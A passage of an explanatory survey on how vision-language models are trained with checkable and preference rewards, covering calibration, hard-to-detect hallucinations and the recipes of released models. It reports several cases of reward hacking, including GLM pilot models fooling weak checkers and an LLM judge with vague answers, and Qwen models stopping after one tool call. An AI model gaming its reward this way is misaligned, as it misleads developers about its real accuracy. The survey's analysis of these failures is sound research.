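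RLCR clearly helps with images too. The last two columns come from DynaMath, a set of generated mathematics problems with images, and show why a separate visual score may be worth having. With the images removed, stated confidence still averaged 53% for the model trained with RLCR, compared with 22% for the one trained with VL-Calibration. Asking for two scores without rewarding the visual one was not enough, and the calibration error stayed at 0.164.

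A missing image is an easy case, however, because it can't mislead the model. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 responses by hand and found that misread images were the main cause of wrong answers given with high confidence. Their significance tests also cover only five rounds of sampling from the same trained model, so the tests don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

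*HumblePRM* (2026) addresses images that are present but ambiguous. It trains a small reward model to score two steps separately: whether the vision-language model describes the scene factually, and whether its confidence fits that evidence. Training with these scores made the model abstain considerably more often on ambiguous images and left its accuracy on clear ones roughly unchanged. However, the reward comes from a trained model rather than a fixed rule.

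### Sorting errors by how often people catch them

When a model's confidence score fails to flag an error, a person has to notice it. An ordinary reward treats all errors alike, even though a user will spot some at once and believe others. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied whether training changes which kind of error remains in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*.

Their dataset, ITHV (Image-Text Hallucination Verifiability), uses a timed procedure from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026). A group of 65 volunteers judged whether statements matched their images. Five people judged each item, with 20 seconds each, and running out of time without an answer counted as a mistake. The results sorted the false statements as follows:

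- If four or five people caught the error, it was obvious.
- If at most two caught it, it was elusive.
- If three caught it, it was elusive when the median response took more than 12 seconds, and otherwise it went into neither group.

When shown a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of the volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. For another image, everyone rejected the claim that it showed a toy gun, while 40% noticed that an object described as a blue candy was a pacifier. The full dataset has 1,114 obvious errors, 715 elusive ones and 899 examples without errors. The tasks include judging a statement, correcting it, and answering multiple-choice or short-answer questions.

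Five judgments are a small sample for classifying a single error. If 60% of people would catch an error, a random group of five would label it obvious 34% of the time and elusive at least 32% of the time. Some elusive errors may also be debatable. Pang and colleagues note that the boat's material is hard to tell from the picture, so a volunteer who accepted "wooden" may not have overlooked anything.

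### Giving elusive errors more weight

Pang and colleagues first trained three models with DAPO, the variant of GRPO, and a reward for correct answers alone. They then trained the same models with DAPO-V, which gives more weight to questions that people find hard:

weight = 1 + k × (1 − share of people who were right)

When k is 1, the question about the wooden boat has a weight of 1.8 and the one about the cloudless sky has a weight of 1.2. If both questions have the same share of correct responses, a wrong answer about the boat therefore changes the model about 1.5 times as much. During training, the program tracks the model's error rate, counting errors more heavily on questions people find hard, and raises k when this rate exceeds a set limit.

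The method adds an extra penalty for wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this penalty when every response is either right or wrong, so Pang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. The penalty only trains the model harder on the questions that people tend to get wrong. It doesn't teach the model to abstain, because the checker counts unnecessary refusals as wrong, and it doesn't reward the model for making its errors easier to see.

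The table shows percent accuracy on the two kinds of question.

| Model | Obvious, untrained | Obvious, DAPO | Obvious, DAPO-V | Elusive, untrained | Elusive, DAPO | Elusive, DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 27.9 | 44.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 37.9 | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 32.7 | 56.8 | 65.1 |

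Accuracy-only training removed 49% to 58% of the mistakes on obvious questions but only 23% to 36% of those on elusive ones, so elusive questions made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. For LLaVA, their share rose from 48% to 59%, if the two kinds of question occur in the same proportions as in the full dataset. The total number of mistakes fell by almost half.

This shift happened because training fixed the easier mistakes faster, and mistakes that people easily notice are apparently often easier for models to learn to avoid. It doesn't require the model to learn to deceive anyone, and the reward didn't depend on whether a person believed the answer.

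DAPO-V raised accuracy on elusive questions by 5.78 to 9.72 points over accuracy-only training, without lowering accuracy on obvious ones. Overall accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Judging from the percentages, the test set probably has about 136 elusive questions, which would give each score a standard error of up to about 4 points. Chance could explain the smallest gain on elusive questions, but it is unlikely to explain all three.

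The weights seem to account for the gain. When Pang and colleagues removed them but still left out the division by the standard deviation, accuracy on elusive questions was slightly lower than with ordinary DAPO. The benefit of adjusting k automatically is less consistent across models. With k fixed at 1, LLaVA kept 7.0 points of its 8.3-point gain and the 3B model kept 6.3 of its 9.7, but the 7B model kept only 0.6 of its 5.8.

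### Do people notice the errors that remain?

In a separate study, Pang and colleagues tested whether people could catch errors in longer descriptions. They had three versions of LLaVA (untrained, trained with DAPO and trained with DAPO-V) describe the same images. They then checked the descriptions against the images and picked out 100 sentences with errors from each version. Ten participants judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it.

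| Version | Errors detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| DAPO-V | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

People missed 30% of the untrained model's errors, 40% after accuracy-only training (DAPO) and 23% after weighted training (DAPO-V). The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 100 sentences per version, each rate could have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and variation among only ten participants adds to that. The 17-point gap between the two training methods is probably real. The 10-point increase in missed errors after DAPO is less certain, and the 7-point decrease after DAPO-V could easily be chance.

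The rise is also hard to reconcile with the question results. By the same calculation as before, elusive questions made up about 55% of LLaVA's mistakes after DAPO-V. That share is smaller than after DAPO but larger than before training, so the model's errors should be harder to detect than they were before training. Describing an image is a different task from answering questions about it, so both results can be right, but the study needs repeating with other models.

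A detection rate also doesn't measure how many errors there are to detect. If people miss 40% of errors instead of 30%, they still miss fewer in total as long as training removes more than a quarter of the errors. Pang and colleagues don't report the number of errors per description. The closest figure is LLaVA's score on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. That score fell only from 29.6% to 28.8% with accuracy-only training (DAPO) and to 28.2% with DAPO-V. If all errors fell in the same proportion, people would miss about 30% more errors after DAPO than before training, and about 28% fewer after DAPO-V. This is a rough estimate, since the CHAIR test used different images and covers only objects.

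The detection rates are probably too high because of how the researchers collected the sentences. They could only include errors they had found themselves, so the study leaves out any they overlooked. There was also only one correct sentence for every ten wrong ones, and the paper doesn't report how often participants rejected the correct ones. A participant who rejected every sentence would have detected every error. A tendency to reject sentences should affect all three versions about equally, though, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates themselves.

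The prompt limits what the study can show about ordinary use. The researchers told the models to describe each image boldly and guess specifically at blurred or partly hidden details instead of calling them "unclear". This produced enough errors to study, but it also ruled out hedging that could have warned readers. Readers have few other cues, since in Zafar and colleagues' medical tests, a response that described the image was no more likely to depend on it than one that didn't. A next experiment could let the models state their confidence in each detail and measure whether people then catch more of the elusive errors.

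## How released models combine checkable answers with other rewards

Companies that release vision-language models also want a suitable tone, clear explanations and useful replies to open questions, which can't be scored against an answer key. They therefore also train on open-ended prompts and use another model to score the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the two kinds of reward as complementary. Checkable rewards usually measure a narrow kind of quality, while human preferences are noisy and differ from person to person.

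### Which tasks a program can check

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes two models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University and explains in unusual detail how their developers assigned tasks to checkers. The GLM team wrote separate checking code for each kind of task, because the same answer can be right in one and wrong in another.

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A number within a tolerance of the key; for other answers, an exact match or a language model's approval |
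| Physics and chemistry | The same, but a language model compares answers that contain units |
| Reading text in images | 1 − (edits needed to reach the key ÷ length of the longer text) |
| Locating objects | The share of boxes that overlap the key sufficiently |
| Long documents | A language model's verdict that the answer means the same as the key |
| General and spatial questions | An exact match or, failing that, a language model's approval |

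If the key is "43" and the model answers "43.0", it gets full marks in mathematics but 0.5 in text recognition, because matching the key takes two edits to a four-character answer.

For most of these tasks, a language model helps only by comparing the response with a stored answer. For open-ended prompts, a reward model scores the response directly. The GLM team gives only a minimal reward to any open-ended response that contains the markers for a final boxed answer, which should discourage the model from using that format in conversation.

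### Where the preference scores come from

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model trained partly on human judgements. Annotators compared several responses to the same prompt on a five-point scale, and marked and explained problems such as hallucinations. ByteDance added artificial rankings built from questions with known answers, with correct responses first, wrong ones next and badly formatted wrong ones last, so the reward model learned about correctness as well as human preferences. It compares two responses at a time, in both orders, because such models tend to favour the response in one position.

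Xiaomi trained two reward models on rankings made by a vision-language model, though it calls this part of its training reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), several vision-language models answered each prompt, and an unnamed "advanced VLM" ranked the answers in pairs. One reward model is for text and the other is for prompts with images.

A table in the same report gives some indication of how reliable such rankings are. On VL-RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, GPT-4o scored 62.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.4%; chance is 50%. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so a judge should do better on ordinary ones. Still, labels that were right 67.4% of the time would have a J of only 0.35, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based mathematics checker that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

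To train Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's Qwen team used either Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 as a judge to score responses on several criteria, and gave it a reference answer for each prompt (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The reference makes judging easier, and the team found that this approach avoids rejecting valid answers with unusual wording. But Qwen3 reads only text, so when it is the judge, it can't check an image detail that the reference leaves out.

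### Two rewards in one batch

ByteDance and Xiaomi both train on a mix of prompts with checkable answers and prompts that need other rewards. In Xiaomi's system, a router sends each response to the right checker or reward model for the task, and every reward is between 0 and 1.

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes a variant of PPO in which one additional network estimates the expected reward for both kinds of prompt, so it matters that the rewards share a scale. The scale matters much less for MiMo-VL, which uses a form of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. As with nearly identical bounding boxes, a trivial difference in preference can therefore change the model as much as the difference between right and wrong. The balance between the two goals then depends mostly on the proportion of each kind of prompt in training, which Xiaomi doesn't publish.

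ByteDance penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy on preference prompts, where reward hacking is the greater risk, and drops the penalty on checkable prompts so that the model can explore. It also gives the reward model only the final solution, without the reasoning. This avoids the kind of pressure on written reasoning that made hacks harder to see in Google's experiment, but it also means the reward model can't penalise a false description of the image that appears only in the reasoning.

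A learned reward model can make mistakes, and it also takes a lot of compute to train. ByteDance used 24,000 GPU hours to train its reward model and 60,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### When a weak checker harms other tasks

The GLM team describes a training run in which poor checkers for some tasks appear to have damaged the whole model. The team had carefully tuned the checker for science and mathematics, but not the checkers for general single-image and multi-image questions. On single-image questions, the model changed its output to raise the reward without becoming more accurate. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the checker. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, a test of science diagrams, fell sharply.

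As in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the model could learn to trigger these errors, but here the harm also spread to questions with a good checker. This spread is plausible because every task updates the same weights. But the GLM team doesn't describe a matching run in which it fixed only the weak checkers, so something else may have contributed. Its early runs were generally unstable, and small changes in the setup could greatly alter the model's output.

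In other pilot runs, the model learned to exploit a language model that judged its answers. After more than 500 iterations, it earned high rewards for answering a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and for describing a speed in a relativity problem as very close to that of light. A rule that requires a number would reject the first answer, which is a good reason to use rules wherever the answer is simple enough for a rule to check.

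The Qwen team found a different loophole when it trained models to examine images with tools over several turns. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another for coherent reasoning about the tools' output. Early models earned both with a single tool call, whatever the task required. The team added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimates for each task. This removes the incentive to stop after one call, but a model could now make needless calls to reach the target.

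More recent systems combine several sources of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), on a later text model from Zhipu, describes a mixture of rules, reward models that output a score, and generative reward models. The scoring models are efficient and give steady signals, but they are easier to hack. Combining reward sources helps if they have different weaknesses, but it won't remove a bias they all share, such as giving higher scores to long, confident answers.

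*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), which presents the successor to GLM-4.5V, describes labelling each training example with its source so that developers can track the reward for each source separately. This would show when a task has stopped improving, but detecting reward hacking would also require a separate test of accuracy.

### Tasks that pull in different directions

Even with good checkers, tasks can interfere with each other. When Xiaomi trained on tasks jointly, it had difficulty matching the results of reinforcement learning on each task alone. It suspects that response length is one cause, since reasoning problems encouraged longer responses while counting and locating objects encouraged shorter ones. It also suspects reward hacking and differences in task difficulty.

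After reinforcement learning, the final model still improved on 34 of the 49 scores in the two main result tables of *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, while 12 scores fell and 3 stayed the same. The table shows some of the largest changes and one score that did not change.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA, finding events in videos | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| VibeEval, open-ended questions graded by GPT-4o | 47.2 | 54.7 |
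| RefCOCO, locating objects | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| CountBench, counting | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| OlympiadBench, competition problems | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Video-MMMU, questions about educational videos | 53.1 | 43.3 |

The Video-MMMU score fell by 9.8 points, while no other score fell by more than 1.2. Xiaomi doesn't explain the drop. The training included videos, but the checkable video task only required the model to say when an event happened.

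*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes the same opposite trends in length. The average response grew at first, then returned to its starting length as shorter perception answers offset longer reasoning. Scores on both kinds of task kept rising over 600 iterations, so opposite trends in length don't have to stop either kind from improving. StepFun has no single-task runs to show whether separate training would have improved scores more.

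To compare specialised with mixed training, the GLM team trained five models from the same version of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Four each trained on a single area (science and mathematics, charts and text recognition, locating objects, or operating software), and the fifth trained on all four. The mixed model did best on science and mathematics, charts and text, and general image questions. In the other two test areas, locating objects and operating software, it did not improve on specialised training.

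Each specialised model saw as many examples of its task as the mixed model did, so the mixed model trained on far more examples in total. For science, the comparison shows that the other tasks helped, or at least that more training did. For general image questions, which none of the models trained on, the extra training alone could explain the mixed model's advantage. All four subjects have largely checkable answers, so the experiment can't show how preference rewards affect accuracy, or the reverse.

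In 2025, the GLM developers reported that skills unrelated to the training tasks survived reinforcement learning quite well. But by April 2026, after joint training on more than 30 kinds of task, they warned in *GLM-5V-Turbo* that skills left out of the training can decline. Sarch and colleagues saw a severe case of this when they left out open-ended tasks and their model began to answer everything tersely. Adding more checkable subjects would not necessarily protect conversational skill, because those subjects may not exercise it.

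### Joint and staged training in 2026

GLM-5V-Turbo still trains on all its tasks together. StepFun used the two kinds of reward in separate stages to train STEP3-VL-10B. The first stage ran for 600 iterations on checkable tasks, with 512 prompts per iteration and 16 responses per prompt, for a total of about 4.9 million responses. The second ran for 300 iterations on open-ended prompts, with 8 responses per prompt, for a total of about 1.2 million. Another 500 iterations, again with checkable rewards, taught the model to combine several of its own attempts at a problem.

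In the preference stage, a generative reward model compares each response with one from a stronger model and reasons about the comparison before giving a score. StepFun also uses model-based penalties for behaviour that a preference score might miss. A response with an invented reference or link gets no reward, and unjustified certainty lowers the reward.

Applying rewards in separate stages makes it easier to see which one caused a change, and it avoids balancing two rewards in one batch. But a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. StepFun intends its preference stage to preserve the reasoning learned before it, but publishes no scores from immediately before and after that stage.

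*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on an NVIDIA model for text, images, video and audio, describes five steps:

1. Preference optimisation on image questions
2. Reinforcement learning on text
3. Reinforcement learning on images
4. Reinforcement learning on images, video, audio and text together
5. A second round on text

The first step's name is misleading, because NVIDIA labelled the responses by whether their outcome was correct. Human preferences enter through the text stages, which combine checkable rewards with human feedback. For the third and fourth steps, NVIDIA lists only rule-based checkers, including letter matching for multiple-choice questions. Letter matching makes up 34% of the checks in the fourth step. Any preference for a helpful or considerate tone in replies about images must therefore come mostly from the model's earlier imitation training or carry over from text.

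### Turning other goals into checkable questions

Developers can sometimes extend an answer key to reward behaviour that it usually doesn't cover, such as abstaining. NVIDIA added about 4,000 prompts, roughly 3% of the 120,000 in the fourth step, in which the question is unanswerable or doesn't match the image, so the correct response is to abstain. But the model earns no reward for abstaining on an answerable question that it finds too hard, so it may learn to recognise mismatched images without learning to recognise when it might be misreading an image.

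The Qwen team uses a similar method against hallucinations that come from habit. A model that has seen thousands of ordinary objects may report the usual number of parts without counting them. Qwen's second stage of reinforcement learning, which follows a stage devoted to reasoning, includes objects with unexpected counts and clocks that are hard to read. The habitual answer is wrong in these cases, so the rule-based checker gives it no reward. This is a sensible use of checkable questions because the developers know in advance which error they want to remove, but it can't correct errors that nobody has thought to write a question about.

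The same stage includes prompts chosen because they often make the model mix languages or repeat itself. These faults are rare in ordinary use, so training on random prompts would seldom penalise them.

### Recipes without ablations

None of these technical reports describes an ablation that repeats the training without preference rewards to isolate their effect on helpfulness, safety or hallucination. StepFun's ablations, for example, compare vision encoders and optimisers, and test a change to the network's architecture.

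The published scores don't show how much the preference reward contributed. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning raised MiMo-VL's Elo rating, a measure based on pairwise comparisons, by slightly more than 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons with the earlier version. GPT-4o chose the winners, so this is a small gain as judged by a single model. The gain also reflects all of the reinforcement learning, including the mathematics and counting tasks, and better answers to those could have raised the rating without any preference reward.

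Comparisons between finished models show even less about the training recipe. Qwen3-VL's largest reasoning model scored 66.7 on HallusionBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 65.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.7. The models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the lead can't show that the counting and clock questions reduced hallucination. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored 100 on the part of a voice benchmark that contains harmful requests, but NVIDIA doesn't report its score before each training stage.

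It is just as hard to tell which training stage caused a loss. The NVIDIA model scored 82.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 89.1 for the text model it was built on, while its score for following instructions rose from 71.5 to 74.2. The preference training could have improved instruction following at the expense of mathematics, but so could the earlier imitation training on images and sound.

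Outside researchers can test how a released model behaves, but this doesn't reveal the cause either. Cho and colleagues gave GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking questions that require several images. In 81% of its wrong answers, the model chose an option it also chose when shown only one of the images, compared with 53% for a wrong option picked at random. The rate was 85% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model trained differently, so this behavior may well predate the GLM team's mixture of rewards.

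Developers who train in stages could answer part of the question without another training run, because they already have the model from the end of each stage. StepFun could ask people to compare responses from before and after its 300 preference iterations, and run the same accuracy, safety and hallucination tests on both versions. A developer who trains on both kinds of reward together would need at least one more run from the same starting model, with the preference prompts replaced by an equal number of checkable ones.
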